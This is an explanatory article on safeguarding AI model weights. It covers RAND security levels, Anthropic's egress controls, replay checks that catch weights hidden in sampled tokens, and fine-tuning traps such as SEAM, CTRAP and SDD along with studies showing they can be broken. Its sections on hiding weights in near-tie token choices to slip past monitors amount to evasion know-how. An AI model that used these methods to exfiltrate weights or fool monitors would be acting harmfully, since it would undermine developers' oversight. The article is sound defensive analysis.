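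Whether a service should stop when its safeguards fail depends partly on how much harm a short lapse could do. Microsoft's main filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a company might decide that a few unfiltered answers are better than an outage. Anthropic thinks that building a biological weapon with a model's help would usually take repeated exchanges over a long period, so a random lapse of a minute would help little. But a lapse that an attacker can cause at will, or prolong for days, is much more dangerous, and a developer can't easily tell at the start which kind it faces. Failing closed is therefore the better default for classifiers that guard against mass-casualty weapons.

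### Someone who holds the plain weights

These safeguards do not constrain someone who has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The serving program enforces the classifier requirement, and that person can load the weights into a different program with no classifier, no fingerprint check and no contact with a key server.

Anthropic gives this as a reason for guarding its weights against theft. The same applies to openly released models. Their developers can publish a classifier alongside the weights and recommend it, but users decide whether to run it. Only a safeguard built into the weights would be part of every copy, and it would have to survive any further training by the holder.

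## Limits that cut off a copy of the weights in transit

Stealing weights over a network means moving a very large file, which takes time and produces traffic that the developer can measure. An egress limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A monitor on the same connection closes the connection if it detects abnormal traffic. Copying triggers the response, which leaves the weights, keys and chips unchanged.

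### How long a theft takes

The 500-billion-weight model in the earlier example fills one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it could send the whole file out in about 13 minutes. With a cap of one gigabyte a day, the transfer would take 1,000 days.

A thief can shorten the transfer by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, shrinking the file to 250 gigabytes. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) notes that four-bit models still perform decently and advises developers to assume a thief will take one. It also recommends setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their stored size. Thieves may find better compression, and part of a model may be enough, since many large models consist of separate "experts" that handle different inputs.

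| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 1,000 days |
| Four-bit copy | 250 GB | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 250 days |
| A tenth of the stored size | 100 GB | 80 seconds | 100 days |

Monitoring without a cap may act too late. If the monitor took one minute to detect a theft at full speed, the thief would already have copied 75 gigabytes, or 30 per cent of the four-bit copy. With the cap, a thief who went unnoticed for a month would have 30 gigabytes, or 12 per cent.

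### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. The last column below shows how long it would take to transfer out a four-bit copy of the one-terabyte model at RAND's example limit.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an outbound limit | Time for a four-bit copy |
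|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None | – |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for one kind of staff access | Over 25 years |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 5% a year, across all connections | 5 years |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 5 months |

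The SL3 limit is the strictest, but it applies only where researchers run their own code on a server that holds the weights. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One account would need almost 21 years to remove the four-bit copy, but an attacker who controlled all 50 could do it in five months. The 50 accounts together could remove 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the 1 per cent limit for a model of this size. A developer therefore has to limit the total across all accounts as well as each researcher's quota.

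At SL4 the limit covers every connection. Hardware, such as a low-capacity cable, enforces it, so an attacker who has taken over the software can't raise it. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent of the weights a year is about 13 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s.

The SL5 figure applies to a network with no outside connection, so it is less loose than it looks. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and each disk or other carrier can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The five months in the table assume that every review fails.

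RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the security and misuse measures that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict how much data can leave the computing environments where weights are kept. Anthropic said that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

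In its fuller report, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new security measures. It did not say what the limits were. It expected to lower them over time, until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits had already helped in another way, by making staff find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

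The ASL-3 security measures are meant to stop roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, including criminal groups and corporate spies. They don't cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights.

Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the early design of its ASL-3 controls, and that it hires penetration testers to simulate attacks. But the report gives no test results for the egress limits, so it doesn't show whether they would stop a capable thief. It also lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work, which matters for egress limits because one exempt connection could be enough to carry the whole model out.

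### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A model's answers to its users are also outbound data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a one-terabyte model whose service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. RAND's example for SL4 would allow 137 megabytes a day, about 7,300 times less. That cap would shut down the service, and raising it enough to keep the service running would let an attacker send out the whole model in a day.

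Giving each server its own small allowance doesn't solve this if the attacker controls many servers. Ten thousand servers could each send a different ten-thousandth of the weights, or 100 megabytes, which is within one day's allowance of 137 megabytes.

The developer therefore needs a way to tell ordinary answers from ones that carry hidden weights. Weights sent as long strings of numbers would be easy to detect, but an attacker who controls the server can hide them in normal-looking text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores the possible next tokens, and the server draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. The attacker can replace the random draw with a code, for example choosing "large" to send a 0 and "big" to send a 1. Both words are plausible, so a filter that looks for strange text would miss the message. An accomplice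 outside asks ordinary questions and decodes the replies.

The defence relies on the fact that the draw isn't truly random. A program generates it from a starting number called a seed. In one common method, the server picks the token i with the largest value of

l_i / T + g_i

where l_i is the model's score for the token, T is a setting that controls how varied the text is, and g_i is an offset calculated from the seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

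Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every prompt, answer and seed, then replaying a random sample on a separate, trusted server. Replaying an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the trusted server can check all the tokens in one pass. The sample can also be small. If a service sends 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent contain hidden data, checking one answer in 1,000 will include about 5,000 of those each day. The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the developer will check.

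Even honest servers don't match the replay perfectly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. About 2 per cent of tokens in the 2025 experiments were open to such changes, and an attacker can hide data in them. If two tokens are acceptable at 2 per cent of positions, the text can carry about 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens.

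On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the data an attacker could hide in the answers to less than 0.5 per cent of what they could otherwise carry. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing the one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. By the same arithmetic, a four-bit copy would take about 50 days. Fifty days still gives the developer much longer to respond, but the stolen model might well still be current.

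### Checking without constant false alarms

The 2025 check tests each token separately, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, but the list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.01 per cent per token would flag about 5 per cent of legitimate 500-token answers, and a rate of 1 per cent would flag almost all of them. Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine the per-token results before acting.

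Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a way to do this. Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The new method takes account of the margin by which the right token should have beaten its nearest rival. Honest servers often pick the wrong token in a near-tie, so a mismatch there is weak evidence of an attack. A mismatch at a wide margin is much harder to explain by rounding. The method sets seven thresholds for the margin, the lowest of which is zero and so counts every mismatch, and keeps a separate running score for each. Every score starts at 1, and after each answer the method multiplies it by

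1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch at or above that score's threshold and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2 for one score. Each answer then multiplies that score by 2.8 if A is 1, or by 0.8 if A is 0. If one honest answer in ten has such a mismatch, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. Six answers in a row with such a mismatch would multiply it by about 482.

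The alarm sounds when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of ever reaching $200, however long they play, and the same mathematics applies to the average score. There is up to another 0.5 per cent risk that any of the estimates q is too low, so the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of users' prompts stay as they were when the developer measured q.

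In tests on four open models, the method raised no false alarms and caught every attack by someone who didn't know the random offsets, typically after 6 to 14 answers. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the 2025 classifier to sound an alarm at the first token it rated "dangerous". It flagged at least 98 per cent of the honest sequences of answers, but this was a harsh test because the 2025 paper had not proposed that rule.

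An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch because he can confine the hidden data to near-ties. The new method always caught the fastest version of this attack on two models, but almost never caught it within 250 answers on the other two. One of the undetected attacks carried 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker using a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, could extract nearly one gigabyte of weights a day and a full four-bit copy in about nine months. A real monitor would see far more than 250 answers and might notice the attack sooner.

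A thief could extract a small secret much faster. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. A thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only that key to decrypt them.

### Backups that look like theft

Backing up the weights, moving them to another cloud company and opening a new data centre all involve sending a full copy across a network. A monitor that measures only the amount of data can't distinguish these transfers from a theft, so staff have to approve them in advance. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and that the approval fix the number of copies. Fixing the destination and time as well would be sensible, because a thief with a general exemption could send the weights anywhere.

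Some surges have no such warning, such as those caused by an unexpectedly popular new product. At SL4, RAND wants an alert for any traffic that doesn't fit a short list of well-understood patterns. Staff would investigate and add harmless patterns to the list, so a developer should expect many alerts at first and more after each change to its systems. Replaying answers can also reveal ordinary software faults, which Rinberg and colleagues count as an advantage because operators want to know about them anyway.

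A false trigger here does little harm compared with the permanent loss of an IBM security module, because closing a connection destroys nothing. If the monitor wrongly stops a one-terabyte backup, staff can reopen the connection and start again, losing at most 13 minutes of transfer time on a 10-gigabit line. Wrongly closing a connection that carries answers to users is more disruptive, because the service stops unless other servers can take over. A developer can therefore set a more sensitive trigger on its backup lines than on the lines that serve customers.

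### Copies that never cross the network

Someone who carries a disk out of the data centre can remove a terabyte without sending anything over the network. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and side channels (unintended signals such as variations in timing or power use). The developer has to rely on encrypted storage, guards and searches to protect against disk theft. RAND's recommendations include regular sweeps for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights at SL4.

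An outbound limit also protects only the copies behind it. If a researcher has left the weights on a less secure server, a thief can take them from there at full speed. The trusted server that replays answers needs the weights too, so it is one more machine to defend.

This approach depends on models being large. A model with 30 billion weights takes only 15 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so an attacker copying out one gigabyte a day would have all of it in 15 days. RAND warns that limiting the rate may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need this protection.

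## Models trained to fail when fine-tuned for harm

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outbound limits and separate classifiers can't control the copies. Researchers have therefore tried to build a tamper response into the weights themselves, so that fine-tuning the model for harm makes it perform worse.

Before release, the developer has to find weights that work normally but deteriorate when someone trains them towards harmful behaviour. The tampering here is fine-tuning, and the attacker's own training program damages the model as it changes the weights, so the protection needs no sensor, battery or key server.

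Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's ordinary refusals. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a case in which researchers removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

### A simulated attacker inside the training loop

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the idea and tried it on a small model. Their goal was modest. An attacker with enough data and computing power can always train a model from nothing, so no change to published weights can make a harmful task impossible. The developer can only take away the head start that the published model provides, which Henderson and colleagues measure as

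head start = best score from the published model − best score from random weights

The attacker gets the same small set of examples and the same number of fine-tuning attempts in both cases. If the head start is zero or less, the published model is no more useful for the harmful task than a blank one.

Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats the following loop.

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would.
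2. After each step, measure the copy's loss on the harmful task. Loss is a measure of error, so a low loss means that the copy has learned the task.
3. Change the original model's weights to reduce the quantity: useful loss − average harmful loss over the K steps.
4. Improve the simulated attacker by adjusting its starting point and the size of its steps.

The third step of this loop changes how the model would behave after someone else trained it, whereas ordinary safety training changes how a model behaves on release.

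On a yes-or-no task, the easiest way to give the copy a high loss is to make it wrong every time, but an attacker could then reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore recalibrate the copy's answers before measuring the loss, so that being consistently wrong no longer produces a high loss.

They tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million weights, using short professional biographies. The useful task was identifying each person's profession, and the task to block was identifying their gender. They first replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their". Without that change, even a model with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage for MLAC to remove.

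After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the researchers attacked the model by trying 50 fine-tuning configurations and keeping the best, and they repeated this search six times. Whatever the number of examples, the attacks worked about as well as they did on random weights. MLAC achieved this by simulating only 16 fine-tuning steps, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000. An older method, which only removes gender information from the model as released, did not hinder the attacker at all.

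The search makes this a fairly demanding test, but it covers only one narrow task on a tiny model. The protected model also learned professions from fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny, which is unsurprising because MLAC had already trained it on professions. Henderson and colleagues left open whether such a model would remain easy to fine-tune for other useful tasks. They also note that the developer must know each harmful use in advance and collect examples of it.

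MLAC makes one task hard to learn. Despite the paper's title, it isn't designed to destroy anything, so in hardware engineering terms it is tamper-resistant, not tamper-responsive.

### The step to large language models

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied the simulated attacker to large models in a method called TAR. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, explain how TAR protects refusals. Each round of training simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model would still prefer refusing to complying. The training also keeps the model's handling of harmless text close to what it was before.

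The 2024 paper used TAR to preserve refusals and to restrict knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It described TAR as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks in the paper's own evaluation. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that another research group repeated the tests with small changes to the attack, and that these changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

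### Why harmful training can damage the model

In 2025, several groups tried a different approach, which lets harmful training proceed but makes it ruin the model's general ability. The clearest example is SEAM, by Wang and colleagues.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, so that the loss falls. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's step changes the weights θ to

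θ − η g_a

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For any small change d in the weights, the harmless loss changes by about d · g_b, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its entry in g_b. Substituting the attacker's step for d gives

change in harmless loss ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the harmless loss falls too, so the attack doesn't make the model worse at harmless tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the harmless loss rises.

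A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose g_a = (2, 1) and η = 0.01.

| g_b | g_a · g_b | Change in harmless loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | −0.04: the model improves slightly |
| (−1, 2) | 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0 | About 0: no effect |
| (−1, −2) | 2×(−1) + 1×(−2) = −4 | +0.04: the model gets worse |

In all three cases the harmful loss falls by 0.01 × (2×2 + 1×1) = 0.05. The attacker therefore sees the same training progress on the harmful examples whether or not the rest of the model is getting worse. A learning rate ten times higher would raise the damage in the last row about tenfold, to 0.4.

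The same arithmetic shows why harmless fine-tuning should be safe. In the last row, a step along g_b reduces the harmless loss by 0.05 and raises the harmful loss by 0.04, so it moves the model further from harmful behaviour.

SEAM produces this opposition by adding the cosine similarity of the two gradients to the loss that the developer minimises. Cosine similarity is the gradients' dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the last row it is −4/5, or −0.8.

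Minimising it exactly would require knowing how every entry in each gradient depends on every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10^19 numbers per gradient. Wang and colleagues avoid this by shifting the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and using the change in them as an estimate.

SEAM also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it raises the loss on harmful answers so that an attacker has to take more fine-tuning steps, each of which damages the model. When Wang and colleagues left out the gradient term, attacks barely affected the model's general ability, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

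The formula is reliable only for a small step from the released weights, because both gradients change as the weights move and nothing keeps them opposed after release.

### How SEAM performed in its designers' tests

Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, using 4,000 harmful and 4,000 harmless examples. Their standard attack used 1,000 other harmful examples and 250 training steps, and they varied its learning rate. In one series of tests, they trained the model with SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from seven others. In the results below, harmfulness is an average score from an automatic classifier, and ability is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, on which random guessing would score roughly 25 per cent.

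| Learning rate, relative to the weakest attack | Unprotected: harmfulness (%) | Unprotected: ability (%) | SEAM: harmfulness (%) | SEAM: ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The unprotected model became very harmful and lost almost no ability. The SEAM model lost more ability as the learning rate rose, as the derivation predicts. At the highest rate it performed close to chance, and its harmfulness score of 0.0 probably means only that the classifier found nothing harmful in nonsensical output.

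Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 per cent while its ability remains above 30 per cent. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison achieved this, but the weakest attack in this table did, with harmfulness of 11.7 per cent and ability of 49.7 per cent. The attack was too weak to trigger the collapse, and the model still learned something from it, although much less than the unprotected model did.

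### An error message and an irrelevant answer

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", also simulates an attacker. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, calculate where one step of harmful training would take the weights, and then train the model so that, from that position, it would answer ordinary conversation with a single fixed word. In their example the word is "error". In symbols, the developer minimises

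L_safe(θ) + λ L_collapse(θ − α g_a)

L_safe is the loss of ordinary safety training at the released weights, and α is the size of the simulated step. L_collapse is low when the model produces only the fixed word, and λ sets the weight of L_collapse. The released model should therefore work normally but produce only the fixed word after one step of harmful fine-tuning.

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuning them on 100 to 500 harmful examples. Without protection, Google's Gemma 2 gave harmful replies 7.1 per cent of the time after 100 examples and 65.5 per cent after 500. With CTRAP, the rate stayed below 3 per cent up to 300 examples, then rose to 7.2 per cent at 400 and 11.3 per cent at 500. Averaged over the five attack sizes, CTRAP reduced the rate from 39.4 to 5.2 per cent on Gemma 2, from 22.4 to 1.5 per cent on Qwen2 and from 34.2 to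 10.4 per cent on Llama 2.

These are large reductions, but the Gemma figures were still rising when the tests stopped. The main results also measure how harmful a model is after an attack, not its general ability. The evidence of collapse includes a sample reply that begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" until it ends.

Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) is simpler. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) collect about 8,000 harmful requests and pair each with a well-written answer to something else. For example, a question about killing a person might be paired with instructions for making coffee. They check that each answer is unrelated to its request, then train the model on the pairs in the usual way.

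Harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to stop giving its old answers to harmful requests. If those answers were refusals, the model unlearns refusing. With SDD, they are good answers, so the attacker's training should reduce the model's general ability to write good answers. Chen and colleagues prove mathematically that this decline can happen under some conditions, but not that it will.

In the SDD paper's tests on the chat version of Llama 2, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of replies with the worst harm rating from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 100 examples raised it to 80 per cent. With SDD, the share stayed at zero. For a model protected by TAR, ten examples raised the share from 3.3 to 56.7 per cent in the same comparison.

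Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a share of zero doesn't mean the replies are harmless. Before any attack, the SDD model's average harm rating was 2.14, about twice the unprotected model's 1.06, possibly because the judge rates irrelevant answers as more harmful than plain refusals. Chen and colleagues also made a version that refuses before giving an irrelevant answer.

SDD reduced the chat model's ability after harmful fine-tuning. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent, and its score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 33.0 to 13.8 per cent. The results don't include an unprotected model after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to SDD.

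### What happened when attackers kept training

Two independent tests published in May 2026 cast doubt on all of these methods. Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens if an attacker keeps training. They tested CTRAP, SDD and four other defences on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three strengths of attack, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during each run.

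All 72 runs on protected models made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest attack on Llama 3.1, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the unprotected model's 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise at about the same stage as without protection.

The intended collapse in ability was often mild. In the strongest attack on a CTRAP version of Zephyr, an open model based on a Mistral model, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell only from 57.4 to 50.1 per cent, a loss that an attacker would probably accept.

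One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr. VAA trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, and it kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model's ability was only 42.5 per cent before the attack, compared with 66.4 per cent for ordinary Zephyr, so the loss would have fallen mostly on honest users. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite VAA, although ability fell to 25.5 per cent in the strongest attack.

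Zloczower and colleagues attribute the erosion to the limited scope of each defence. CTRAP simulates one harmful step, SEAM sets gradients in opposition at the released weights, and VAA trains against limited changes. Continued training eventually takes the model beyond the region that the developer prepared. A defender could simulate longer attacks but has to stop before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterwards. Zloczower and colleagues cite a similar point from earlier security research, that an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000.

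Their study is also limited because they ran each combination once, used one set of harmful examples and did not test SEAM. VAA might have failed on Zephyr under a longer attack than any they ran. The test is also somewhat unfair to CTRAP, which Yi and colleagues designed for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and decides how long training lasts.

In the other test, Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful answers from models defended with SEAM and with TAR without triggering the trap, and SEAM failed more often. They propose an addition to the training that reduced the success of their attacks by 10 to 20 per cent, which would leave many of the attacks working.

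The defenders anticipated some of these difficulties. Wang and colleagues listed attacks that preserve a model's general ability as a subject for future research. Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence and expected adversaries to learn to overcome some of the techniques.

### Starting again from a saved copy

Unlike a security module that permanently erases its only key, a self-destructing model lets an attacker try again as many times as they can pay for, because the response damages only the copy in training. Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed SEAM model is extremely hard to restore, but the attacker can delete it, load the original file and try something else.

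A response that nearly always works can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers can learn from each failure about what triggers the collapse. Attempts are also cheap, because a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps costs very little compared with training the model.

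Training a model to fail under harmful fine-tuning makes more sense on a fine-tuning service, where the company keeps the weights. The customer can't reload the weights in private, and the company sees every dataset and can close an account after one suspicious collapse. The company can also screen the data before training starts, so the induced failure would be a second line of defence.

### Leaving the knowledge out

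In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing dangerous knowledge from the training data, so the model learned much less of it. Refusals and traps, by contrast, leave that knowledge in the weights and are meant to keep people from accessing it.

The filter screens for biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. A program first checks each document for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two such terms pass without further review, and these made up about 92 per cent of the main training data. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The stricter version removes every document with two or more of the terms. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

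O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological threat material, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training could resist. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of this comparison, partly because it is expensive and delicate to apply, and partly because earlier studies had found that it gave weak protection against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

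This resistance isn't directly comparable with the results of Zloczower and colleagues, who measured how usefully models answered harmful requests in general. A few examples are enough to undo a refusal because the model can already produce the answer, but teaching it a subject that its training data barely covered takes a lot of text, which the attacker has to find.

A filtered model has no tamper response, so it can't have a false trigger. The filter can wrongly remove harmless biology documents from the training data, but this happens before release. The stricter filter discarded over 8 per cent of the documents, and a biologist might notice gaps in the model's knowledge that general tests miss.

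Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. Combining filtering with another defence helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Developers also have to filter the data before training, so the method can't repair an existing model. It works better against harms that depend on specialised knowledge than against harms such as abusive writing, which need little such knowledge.

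### When harmless fine-tuning sets off the trap

A false trigger here is a legitimate fine-tuning run that damages the model. The designers' own tests suggest that this rarely happens in routine work. The table shows the accuracy of models with and without a trap after fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

| Trap and model | Task | Unprotected (%) | Protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, Llama 2 7B | Sorting news | 90.0 | 89.7 |
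| SEAM, Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| CTRAP, Llama 2 7B | School mathematics | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| CTRAP, Qwen2 7B | School mathematics | 60.5 | 57.5 |
| CTRAP, Gemma 2 9B | School mathematics | 50.7 | 53.8 |

The largest loss is three points, and Gemma 2 gained about as much. Yi and colleagues used 1,000 test questions, so chance alone could produce gaps of this size. SDD also passed this kind of test, with the chat model's MMLU score rising from 47.0 to 49.1 per cent after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

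But news and mathematics are nothing like the material the traps are meant to block. A trap's response depends on how the training text changes the weights, whatever the purpose of the training. A company might fine-tune a model on hate speech to detect it, a security firm on malicious code, or a hospital on records of poisoning. Their data could change the weights in much the same way as an attacker's.

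The closest test to these cases used 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous. After fine-tuning on them, the SEAM model's ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4 per cent, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16 to 8 per cent. This is encouraging, but unlike a hate-speech dataset, the questions and answers contained no truly harmful material.

A few harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset also seem unlikely to wreck a SEAM model. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, training lowered the model's ability from 50.9 to 50.8 per cent. Harmfulness reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for the unprotected model. The harmless examples probably offset the damage, since they move the weights in the opposite direction.

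Some protected models perform worse even if nobody fine-tunes them, as VAA's results on Zephyr show. Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM and TAR generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. Wang and colleagues had measured a loss of less than one percentage point for SEAM, but they used multiple-choice tests, which may miss a decline in the quality of longer answers.

False triggers may also be hard to recognise. A bank's security module stops working when it erases its keys, whereas a fine-tuned model may only become somewhat less accurate, and its owner may blame the data. An owner who finds the problem before using the model can reload a saved copy of the original weights, as an attacker can, and lose only one training run. If nobody checks, the damaged model may go into service and give bad advice.

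### Who would be liable

The developer who built the trap, the company that fine-tuned the model or the organisation that deployed it could be responsible for that advice. Henderson and colleagues mention a proposal for the EU's AI Act that would have imposed liability for open-source models. Such a rule might encourage developers to build traps, because they could cite them as evidence that they tried to prevent misuse. It would not settle who pays when a trap ruins a legitimate customer's model.

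The answer would probably depend on the contract and on what the developer had disclosed. Open models often come with licences that disclaim warranties, such as Apache 2.0, which covers Qwen3. But a court might be less willing to apply such a disclaimer to a fault the developer had deliberately introduced and kept secret. A company that knew about the trap could test for it after each training run, and would have a weaker complaint if it hadn't.

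Henderson and colleagues suggest that future designs might hide their triggers to make them harder to remove. Honest users would then not know which data to avoid. Attackers might soon find the triggers anyway, since they can fine-tune spare copies until one collapses.

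## Civilian products that disabled themselves after repair

Undisclosed triggers have already caused problems in two civilian products, Apple's iPhone and a Polish regional train. Both stopped working for lawful owners, often after an independent repair. Apple has admitted the main facts of its case. Newag, the train maker, denies researchers' claims about its trains, and the courts have not yet ruled.

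### Why Apple paired the sensor with the phone

These iPhones had a fingerprint reader, Touch ID, in the home button, which owners used to unlock the phone and approve payments. The phone keeps an encrypted template of the fingerprint that only its Secure Enclave, an isolated processor, can read. According to Apple, the factory gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared random key that no other pair has. The two use this key to encrypt the data they exchange, so the phone's main processor can pass the data along but can't read it.

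Pairing is meant to stop someone from planting a malicious sensor. iMore's *Apple took Touch ID security one step further* describes how such a sensor could capture the owner's fingerprint for an attacker while also passing it to the phone, which would work normally. Fortune (2016) reported Apple's explanation that a substitute sensor might gain access to the Secure Enclave.

A spare sensor from an honest repair shop also lacks the factory key. The phone can test whether a sensor has the right key, but it can't determine why somebody fitted a different one. The owner may not know that the sensor was replaced, because fixing a screen sometimes involves replacing it, as The Independent noted. The check may also have failed on phones that nobody had repaired, since MacDailyNews' *‘Error 53’ fury mounts as Apple software update kills some iPhones* (2016) quotes a Guardian report that some affected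 phones had only been damaged.

In everyday use, a failed check switched off Touch ID and Apple Pay, but the rest of the phone still worked. Another check ran when the owner updated or restored the phone through a computer. If the phone failed it, the computer displayed "Error 53" and the phone stopped working entirely. An owner could therefore use a repaired phone for months before an update disabled it.

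Apple gave no warning of this, as Cipriani (2016) pointed out in *Apple Apologizes, Releases Update to Fix Broken iPhones*. The court record in Australia shows that some phones had failed this way before February 2015, and that updates to iOS 8 could cause the failure. Cipriani dated the practice later, to the release of iOS 9 in September 2015. iFixit's *What’s Up With Error 53* reported a dramatic rise in cases after that release, which may be why the problem looked new.

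### Apple's two explanations and its fix

When the story broke in early February 2016, Apple defended Error 53 as the result of security checks that protected its customers. A Seattle law firm had filed a class action by 18 February, when Apple apologised. Apple now said the check was "designed to be a factory test" of Touch ID and should never have affected customers.

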